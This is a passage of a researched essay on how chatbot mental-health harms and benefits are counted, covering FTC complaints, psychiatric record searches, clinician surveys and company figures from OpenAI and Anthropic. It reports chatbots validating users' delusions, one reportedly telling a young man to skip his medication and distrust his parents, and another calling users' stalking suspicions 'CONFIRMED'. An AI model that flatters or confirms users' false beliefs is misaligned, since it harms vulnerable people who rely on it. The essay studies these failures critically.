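The coding rules hide some harms even in cases that became public. The researchers gave each incident only one code for harm to the individual child. They coded the death of Megan Garcia's son, which followed months of attachment to a chatbot, as a loss of life in the physical category, so the psychological total leaves out any dependency or distress before the death. Using one code is a reasonable way to avoid counting an incident twice, but it makes slower harms look rarer whenever they end in something worse.

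### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, keeps a record of complaints that does not depend on editors. Anyone can submit a complaint through its website, including people whose problem is too small to interest a lawyer or a newspaper.

In October 2025 the magazine Wired reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, obtained through a public records request. They dated from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 to August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters, such as subscriptions people could not cancel or answers they found disappointing. At least seven described delusions, paranoia or other psychological crises. In one of these, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

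About 4% of the FTC complaints are serious, which is far lower than the share of cases in the news or the lawsuits that involve deaths or hospital admissions. But this figure is weak evidence about users in general, because few people complain to the FTC. They have to know that the agency exists and see their problem as a consumer issue, which is more natural after an unwanted charge than after a breakdown. The FTC also does not verify complaints before recording them.

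Few people file complaints, even when they have lost money. Keith Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) found that only 4.8% of American fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The share of people psychologically harmed by chatbots who complain is unknown, but 200 complaints in almost three years about a product with hundreds of millions of users suggest that it is very low.

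The psychological complaints that Wired described all dated from March to August 2025. Use and news coverage were both growing then, so the timing does not show that ChatGPT had become more harmful.

### What the databases are good for

The people who run the databases know about most of these problems. The OECD describes its monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor", and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the data as a measure of how much coverage each subject receives. Atherton argues for collecting cases on the grounds that "without tracking failures, we can't fix them", which does not require the cases to be representative.

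A collection also lets people notice similarities between cases that looked isolated. The entries Atherton added in summer 2026 include attacks in the United States, Finland and Israel in which the attacker had allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Each was a local crime story, but together they give companies a good reason to test how their chatbots respond to someone planning violence, since a few genuine cases are enough to justify such a test.

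Reading the entries can also reveal more than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the self-driving reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped, which the monthly totals had not shown. They already knew the DMV figures, so this was not a blind test. Still, an expert who reads the reports can at least tell a new danger from another article about an old one.

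The databases can also provide a minimum for the true number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues, who include a member of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum. This is plausible for the six individual cases they found in 2025, but not for the figure of 10,014 to 110,025, most of which came from statements about users in general. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms, so even a cleaned count is a minimum only for what people have alleged. A minimum for harm that chatbots caused would have to exclude any case in which the allegation was false or the chatbot made no difference.

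For chatbots and self-harm, the minimum is also too low to be very useful. Raising it from six to 60 would not noticeably change Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimate of 4 million bad conversations in 2025.

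## What clinical records capture

Health records have two advantages over lawsuits, news stories and incident databases. Hospitals record how many patients they treat, so researchers can divide the cases they find by the total number of patients. Clinicians also write notes on every patient, including those whose stories would not interest a lawyer or a reporter. But a chatbot's effect shows up in the notes only if the person gets care, the chatbot is mentioned, the clinician takes it seriously enough to write it down, and the note contains words that researchers later search for.

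Each step misses some people. Someone sure they have made a great discovery has little reason to see a psychiatrist. Jim, the English sign-maker, entered a psychiatric hospital, but a keyword search would probably have missed him until someone connected his illness with Grok, months later.

### Two searches of psychiatric notes

Bergson and colleagues searched 578,058 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, dated December 2022 to April 2026, and published their study in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. The search found 73 patients, of whom 28 had AI psychosis. Those 28 were 0.013% of the 215,712 patients in mental health care there.

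The search covered only patients with a psychotic disorder, so it would have missed someone without one whose eating disorder worsened while a chatbot counted their calories. There was also no category for helpful use. If a chatbot had persuaded a patient to keep taking medication, the closest label would have been "neutral", the same as for a recipe request.

The researchers then sorted the 28 cases by how the chatbot and the illness seemed to interact. In 18 the chatbot was an "amplifier", meaning it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the "object" of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted no type. None were classed as "coauthor", in which the user and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many exchanges. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because raters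 who have a clinician's notes but not full chat logs like those Moore and colleagues analysed will often be unable to tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral patients and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger in a first episode, whereas a patient with long-standing schizophrenia already has an explanation in the chart. The notes don't contain enough information to distinguish these possibilities. A first episode also doesn't mean the patient was previously well, since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment.

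A Danish study defined harm more broadly. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. The team searched 10.7 million notes, dated September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT itself had suggested. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors read them and agreed that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The rest had less common problems such as mania and obsessions. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI girlfriend".

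The Danish team also found 32 patients for whom the chatbot seemed to serve a constructive purpose, such as explaining an illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used one for practical tasks. Unlike courts and most newspapers, these notes recorded apparent benefits almost as often as harms, which were found in 38 patients. But that ratio is weak evidence of the balance among patients, because clinicians mostly write about what is going wrong and may not record that a patient sleeps better after talking to ChatGPT. The university's press release also gave the benefits less prominence, listing the 38 harmed patients among its facts but mentioning the constructive uses without a number.

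### What patients do not tell their clinicians

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of new patients at a German university hospital's psychotherapy clinic. For six months from October 2025, the clinic asked them whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health, instead of waiting for the subject to come up. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) said yes. In the Danish records, only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any purpose.

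The German figure is about 130 times as high. The two groups had different illnesses, and most of the Danish notes are older, so the ratio does not measure how much the Danish notes missed. Still, those differences seem very unlikely to explain the whole gap. The German patients also reported failures that would rarely reach a medical record. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those had not found it helpful.

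In a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not told anyone, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*). Many had a chance to tell a physician, since young people who had recently talked to one about their mental health were more likely than others to have used a chatbot this way. But the survey did not ask specifically about telling a physician, as Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Parallel Consultation*, so the 63% figure does not measure how many kept it from their doctors.

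*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for support. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 (83%) had not told their therapist about this use. Half of the 42 had finished treatment, some perhaps before they ever tried a chatbot. But even if all 21 former patients were among the 35, 14 of the 21 students still in treatment had not told their therapist.

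A Polish survey produced almost the same percentage for a different measure. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 428 of 519 people who had used AI before a visit (82.5%) said they had not told a physician. The paper warns against reading this as a rate of non-disclosure, because the survey did not establish that the visit took place.

When patients don't mention their chatbot use, clinical records probably miss some outcomes more than others. If a patient arrives in acute psychosis, relatives may bring up the chatbot themselves, but nobody is likely to do that for someone who has grown slightly more dependent on ChatGPT or slightly less anxious because of it.

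### How awareness raises the count

When staff start asking about chatbots, documented cases can rise even if the harm has not changed. In Denmark, notes describing potentially harmful use became more common over time, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He welcomed that awareness because he believes the recorded cases are "only the tip of the iceberg". Some cases very likely went unrecorded, but the notes cannot show how many.

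Counts may soon rise again for the same reason. According to Chatterjee's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (2026), another JAMA Psychiatry paper suggests that therapists should regularly ask patients about using AI for emotional support, as they do about sleep and alcohol. If many therapists take this advice, a jump in documented harm in 2027 would be weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous. Counts of benefits should rise too, if therapists record them.

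### Percentages with different denominators

Five percentages from these studies and from OpenAI look as if they measure the same thing:

| Population | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health patients, Tennessee | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | 40 months | 0.013% |
| Mental health patients, Tennessee | The same, plus delusions about AI without documented chatbot use | 40 months | 0.026% |
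| Psychiatric patients, Denmark | Any apparent harm to mental health | 33 months | 0.070% |
| Psychiatric patients, Denmark | Delusions only | 33 months | 0.020% |
| ChatGPT users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 1 week | 0.07% |

The two hospital studies' headline figures are 0.013% in Tennessee and 0.070% in Denmark, but most of this fivefold gap comes from different case definitions. If only delusions count, the Danish share falls to 0.020%, which is lower than the Tennessee share under its looser definition. The study periods also differ, as the Danish search began three months before ChatGPT existed and ended ten months before the Tennessee one. Both denominators include patients who never used a chatbot, so neither percentage is a risk per user.

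Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as "conditional on" a diagnosis of psychosis. All 28 cases had that diagnosis, but the 215,712 patients in the denominator included everyone in mental health care. If 5% (an invented figure) of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among patients with psychosis would be 0.26%, twenty times as high.

They also write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, though OpenAI's figure is more than five times as large. The Danish share matches OpenAI's figure almost exactly, but only by coincidence.

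OpenAI's estimate covers ChatGPT users in general, few of whom are psychiatric patients. Measured the same way, psychiatric patients should show signs of psychosis far more often than the general public. OpenAI also looked for signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had made anyone worse, while the Tennessee raters required both a diagnosis and a judgement that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. OpenAI could count a user who was already manic and asked ChatGPT for a train timetable, but the Tennessee raters could not.

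The difference in period is just as serious, because a weekly share cannot be converted into a share over 40 months without knowing how often the same people reappear. In a fixed group of users who are active every week, the total over the Tennessee study's 176 weeks would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs each week, and about 12% (176 × 0.07%) if different people did each week. The comparable figure could therefore be anywhere from five to over 900 times the hospital's. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) also misreports OpenAI's weekly share as a monthly one.

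A different case definition can change the number even more. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 952 people in the final sample, 267 scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. Between 13% and 31% of those 267 agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI, such as paranoid thoughts about it. These shares are at least a thousand times the Tennessee figure, but agreeing with a statement in an online survey is very different from being diagnosed with psychosis by a clinician. Buck and Maheux say it is unclear whether chatbots help or harm this group overall.

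### Asking the clinicians

Journalists and professional bodies have also asked clinicians what they see. In January 2026, The New York Times published the overwhelmingly negative experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Becker's does not report how many clinicians the newspaper approached or how it found them. Clinicians with an alarming case had more reason to respond, so these accounts can't show how common such cases are.

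One respondent, a forensic psychiatrist in California, did supply a denominator. She had evaluated about 30 people for violent felony charges in a year, and chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them. That is about 7%, but only of people who had already been arrested and referred for psychiatric evaluation. Another respondent, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated. Bergson and colleagues studied the same hospital, so some of the seven may also be among their 28.

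In April 2026 the American Psychological Association instead invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 did (*Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*). Their answers were more mixed than those the Times received. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said that patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills, 36% had seen a patient become dependent, and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions develop. The most common answer, at 68%, was that patients felt supported or validated, though validation may be the problem for a patient with a delusion.

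Inviting psychologists at random does little to prevent selection bias when only 6.3% complete the survey. More than three-quarters of respondents said their patients discussed AI in therapy. If none of the psychologists who didn't complete the survey had such patients, the true share would be about 5%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule out any share between 5% and nearly 100%.

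The share of clinicians who have seen something is also much larger than the share of patients it happened to. If a psychologist has 40 patients and each has a 4% chance of mentioning a chatbot, the chance that at least one does is about 80% (1 − 0.96⁴⁰). In the same way, 15% of psychologists could have seen delusions even if only a tiny fraction of patients had them.

Loose wording makes some polls almost impossible to interpret. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked respondents whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and 31 of 93 said yes. Its summary describes these 31 as having encountered someone, either directly or through a close colleague, who used AI for mental health purposes. Such use is ordinary behaviour, whereas the question was about a possible harm. If encounters through colleagues count, several respondents may also have been counting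 the same patient.

### Published case reports

A case report describes one patient in detail and does not try to count cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises one about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her and assured her that she was not crazy. Her doctors also recorded that she had been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, details that a plaintiff's lawyer would have less reason to stress. She seems to be the same woman as in the Times article, so anyone adding newspaper cases to journal cases would probably count her twice.

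Case reports can also show effects that a keyword count would miss. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had improved little after six weeks of treatment for a first psychotic episode. His parents reported that he had become more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In the case that Shah and Morrin describe, the doctors thought the chatbot had affected how the man engaged with treatment. A psychiatrist can learn from just one or two such reports what to ask when a patient is not getting better.

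The cases that doctors publish are usually unusual ones. Writing up a case takes time, often requires the patient's consent, and is easiest when the chat logs survive. Journals, like newspapers, also prefer something new, so a case report is unlikely to describe a patient who asked ChatGPT about side effects and then took her pills as prescribed.

Psychiatrists also tend to report cases they can examine. Kahlon and colleagues cite a review that found 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use but only two of depression and suicide. By contrast, more than half of the press articles that Chung and colleagues coded reported a suicide. A psychiatrist can interview a living patient about a delusion, while a death makes a more powerful news story. Clinical reports and press coverage can therefore give opposite impressions of which harm is more common.

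The number of published cases is uncertain. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that numbers its sources as cases, lists an expert commentary as case 21 and a review of other research as case 22, neither of which is a patient. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, so it is often unclear whether someone had a new psychosis, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness, or a strange belief that fell short of a disorder. A clinician who sees the same patient for months is much more likely to tell these apart than a reporter or a court.

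## What companies measure and choose to publish

A hospital can count only the patients who come in, and only some of their notes mention a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversations themselves, including those of users who saw nothing worth reporting. It also knows roughly how many people used the chatbot in a given week, so it can calculate a rate. Outsiders rarely can because most usage data is not public, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

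The company usually cannot see what the user did next. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medication and then closes the app may have stopped taking it, phoned a doctor or forgotten the question. If a heavy user never comes back, the company can't tell whether they recovered, switched to a rival or died. Good outcomes are just as hard to see, since few people return to tell ChatGPT that a talk with their sister went well.

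A company can also hold conversations without searching them for signs of harm. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress, when users were already having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report. People can read only a tiny share of the conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Software can cover far more. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI models now look for problems in millions of conversations and describe the apparent effect on the user, though they have to infer that effect from the text.

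### OpenAI's three percentages

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post dated 27 October 2025. It contains estimates for three kinds of warning sign:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
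| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The definitions sometimes differ between the two columns. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each sign, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for the signs in current ChatGPT traffic. It called the results initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved. The post doesn't give the number of conversations analysed, the dates or the detection system's error rates, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

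Platformer multiplied the percentages by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, which gives 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. The same arithmetic gives 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Adding the three groups would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs.

The figures count a suicidal user whether ChatGPT persuades her to call a crisis line or encourages her to kill herself, so the people counted were not necessarily harmed by ChatGPT. The figures also omit many people it did harm, such as a user who followed its bad medical advice but was not in distress.

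OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut ChatGPT's undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August version. It did not publish the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, but the test was deliberately hard, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across three subjects.

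### How small errors distort a rare sign

Even a very accurate detector can give a misleading rate when the sign it looks for is rare. Suppose that 0.07% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, and for most purposes they would be excellent. Among a million users, the results would be:

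| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Sign absent | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. Only 39% of the people it flags (630 of 1,629) show the sign. False alarms outnumber true cases because people without the sign outnumber those with it by more than 1,400 to one.

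With known error rates, a company can correct the figure:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If OpenAI's 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, its false-positive rate must be below 0.07%, since otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed the total. The true share could still vary a lot. With a detection rate of 90%, it would be 0.078% if there were no false positives, but only 0.011% if the false-positive rate were 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it doesn't say in the post whether it did. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the real cases.

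The classifier must be even more accurate if it works message by message. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week. Heavy users would then look more troubled than light users even if both groups were equally well.

False positives can also hide progress. If the true share in the example halved to 0.035%, the flagged share would fall by only about a fifth, from 0.163% to 0.131%. Staff could estimate the number of false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, they would have to check about 14,000 unflagged users to expect to find one.

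### One and a half million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, includes far more detail about its methods. The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

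A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three risks. It also rated four conditions that might make the risks worse, such as vulnerability or emotional attachment. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the researchers saw only counts and summaries of similar cases.

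Severe potential for false beliefs, which includes confirming a user's delusions or presenting made-up information as fact, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rate was about 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and also below 1 in 1,000 for moral judgements. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability in the user. Lowering the threshold to include moderate potential for false beliefs raises the count to at least 7,200 conversations, or 0.48% of the sample, which is more than six times the severe figure.

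The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, because many people who act on bad advice never come back to complain.

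Rare events are a problem here too. The researchers checked Opus's ratings against human ratings of 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is reasonable support for the broad patterns but very little support for a rate of 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, there would be about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole total. A check of 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even with no such errors among the 50, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

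The printed margins of error cover only random sampling error, so they are much too narrow. There are also errors in the other direction. In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers tested the classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of examples, so even those figures may not be minimums. They warn readers not to treat any of their rates as precise.

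The summaries are still good evidence that such conversations occur. In some, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked by relatives or intelligence agencies were "CONFIRMED".

The average rate for Claude also can't be applied to other chatbots, because people use them for different things. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October 2026, coding help made up only 4.6% of requests to ChatGPT and practical advice 28.1%. ChatGPT could therefore have a much higher average rate even if the two chatbots behaved identically on every subject.

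### Approval from the users at risk

Companies could try to measure benefit by asking users whether they liked a conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined such ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

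A company that treated approval as benefit would therefore count some of its worst conversations as successes. James, who spent $900 trying to free ChatGPT, would probably have given it a thumbs up every day. The result doesn't show that users preferred the risky replies, since they rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative. The users who gave ratings are also a selected group, because most people never click thumbs up or thumbs down.

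The same sample shows how selection can distort a trend. Risky conversations became more common in it between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. But the researchers point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over a wrong answer, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. They could not determine how much of the rise came from the models, the users or the decision to leave a rating.

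### Which figures come out

A company can decide whether and when to publish a figure, and what to publish with it. OpenAI released its three percentages together with the news that a better model was already in place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the DT Next op-ed *Moral hazard* that the company had left out earlier figures that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. The estimates date from when GPT-5 was the default model, so the public has no comparable percentages for the spring of 2025, when users mostly talked to GPT-4o, the model blamed in many of the lawsuits.

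OpenAI does not seem to have updated the three percentages since, though it has published other numbers. In May 2026 it reported on a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up slowly, but the results measured the quality of replies in tests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks how many people use ChatGPT and for what. These usage numbers help estimate exposure, but without new estimates of distress we can't tell whether the share of users in distress has changed.

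Some published figures seem chosen to reassure. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That share includes anyone who asks even one homework question, including a teenager who then spends six hours discussing whether life is worth living.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average can be this low even if a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily, and those are the users most people worry about. If 20 million teenagers used ChatGPT (an invented number), 2% would be 400,000.

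OpenAI reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they were reminded to take a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Someone who has been chatting long enough to get a reminder may be about to stop anyway, so testing whether the reminders work would require comparing these conversations with similar ones that had no reminder.

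On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, in which outside testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Their tests show that alerts can fail, but not how often they fail for real families. OpenAI could estimate that rate more closely from its own records. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered both reports, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would have learned about time spent and not about the missing alerts.

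Publishing only some of a set of accurate figures can mislead readers as badly as publishing wrong ones. Suppose a company tracks ten measures of its chatbot's safety. Over a year the chatbot's safety doesn't change, but by chance five measures improve slightly and five get worse. If the company publishes only the five that improved, every number will be correct, but readers will believe that the chatbot has become safer.

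Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, allowed publication of the finding that users often approve of risky conversations. It has also let outsiders choose some of the research questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that in a pilot in spring 2026, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but could not block results for being inconvenient.

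The outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, and Claude itself had sorted the conversations. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but those chats were more casual. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The pilot gave Anthropic less control over which questions were asked, but the outside researchers still had to rely on Anthropic's tool and could not follow users after they logged off.

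### When silence is bad news

A company that doesn't publish its figures may be hiding bad ones, since we would expect it to publish good ones. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out when this inference holds.

In a simple model, five chatbot companies have products that seriously harm 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 users in every 100,000. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it. If none of them publishes, the public assumes that each has the average rate, 3. The two safest companies can look safer by publishing. The public then assumes that the other three average 4, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes too. The remaining two now average 4.5, so the company with a rate of 4 publishes, and the public can work out the last company's rate.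 In this model, it is rational for the public to assume the worst about any company that doesn't publish.

The argument depends on the public knowing that the company has measured its rate. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that companies can hide bad news when the public is unsure of this. If we add five companies that have never measured their rates, and those rates also average 3, the companies with rates of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. But the seven silent companies average about 3.4, so the company with a rate of 4 would look worse if it published, and the company with a rate of 5 can hide too.

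This fits chatbots better than the original model does. Before OpenAI began searching for signs of distress, its silence about them showed mostly that it had not looked. A company may even prefer not to look, because counting its suicidal users would make it harder to tell a jury that it did not know about them. Silence is more informative once a company has shown that it can measure something. OpenAI has not updated its three percentages, but this is only a modest reason for suspicion, because the original post warned that later measurements might not be comparable, and the company faced seven more lawsuits within two weeks of publishing it.

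Outsiders can't check OpenAI's 0.07% figure, and a rival could report 0.01% by using a narrower definition of psychosis. A careful company with a broad definition might then look more dangerous than a careless one. Publishing can also hurt a company, since journalists convert the percentage into hundreds of thousands of people, plaintiffs can quote it, and the AI Incident Database logged OpenAI's statement as an incident.

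Finally, the public has to notice when a company publishes nothing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players with unfavourable information often withheld it, and the other players were not suspicious enough of their silence. News coverage probably makes this worse for chatbots, because a company that publishes a worrying number is more likely to make headlines than one that publishes nothing.

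Some reasons for not publishing would apply even to a company with nothing to hide. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and even a summary can identify someone if the group it describes is small enough. Publishing details of how a detector works can help people evade it. The most useful figure would be how users were doing a month later, but to get it a company would have to contact people who had confided in its chatbot during a crisis, or link their conversations to medical records. Many users would regard either as a betrayal unless they had agreed to it beforehand, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

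## Who is counted in surveys and trials of benefit

Companies rarely see how users fare after a conversation, and when a chatbot helps someone, usually nobody else records it either. If a chatbot correctly tells a parent that a child's fever can wait until morning, the parent stays home and the hospital has no record of the case. If it tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital will record his heart attack but probably not that he called on a chatbot's advice.

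Averted harm is even harder to find. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 distressed users would attempt suicide without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. The chatbot prevents five attempts, but none of the 9,985 users who don't attempt suicide can know whether they are among the five. The benefit appears only as a difference between the two totals. The lack of recorded cases is not evidence of a large hidden benefit, because there would also be none if chatbots prevented nothing. Researchers have to look for averted harm by surveying users or running trials, and both methods miss some people.

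### What users report

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Respondents came from a commercial panel of people who take surveys for money, with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it was unlikely to attract mainly AI enthusiasts. Respondents reported how many days in a typical week they used generative AI or chatbots for mental health concerns, which could include ordinary personal difficulties. Of these respondents, 35% did so at least one day a week, and 5.5% were heavy users, including people who did so every day.

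The question counts former users as non-users. Someone who tried ChatGPT in the summer, found it useless or frightening and stopped would answer "0 days". Current users rated AI support much more favourably than non-users did, but survivorship bias could produce this gap even if chatbots helped nobody.

Ueda also asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI. Of these 511 people, 28% reported fewer visits and 14% reported more. But among those currently seeing a professional, 26% reported more visits and 16% reported fewer. The overall decline came from people who had stopped treatment, who are naturally more likely to report fewer visits. They may have replaced good care with a chatbot, but they may also have recovered or lost their insurance.

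Surveys that ask whether people have *ever* used a chatbot include those who have stopped. McBain and colleagues asked this in their survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had used one for mental health advice, and 92% of those users called the advice helpful, though only 25% called it "very" helpful. The other 8% said it was not helpful. The published results have no category for advice that made things worse.

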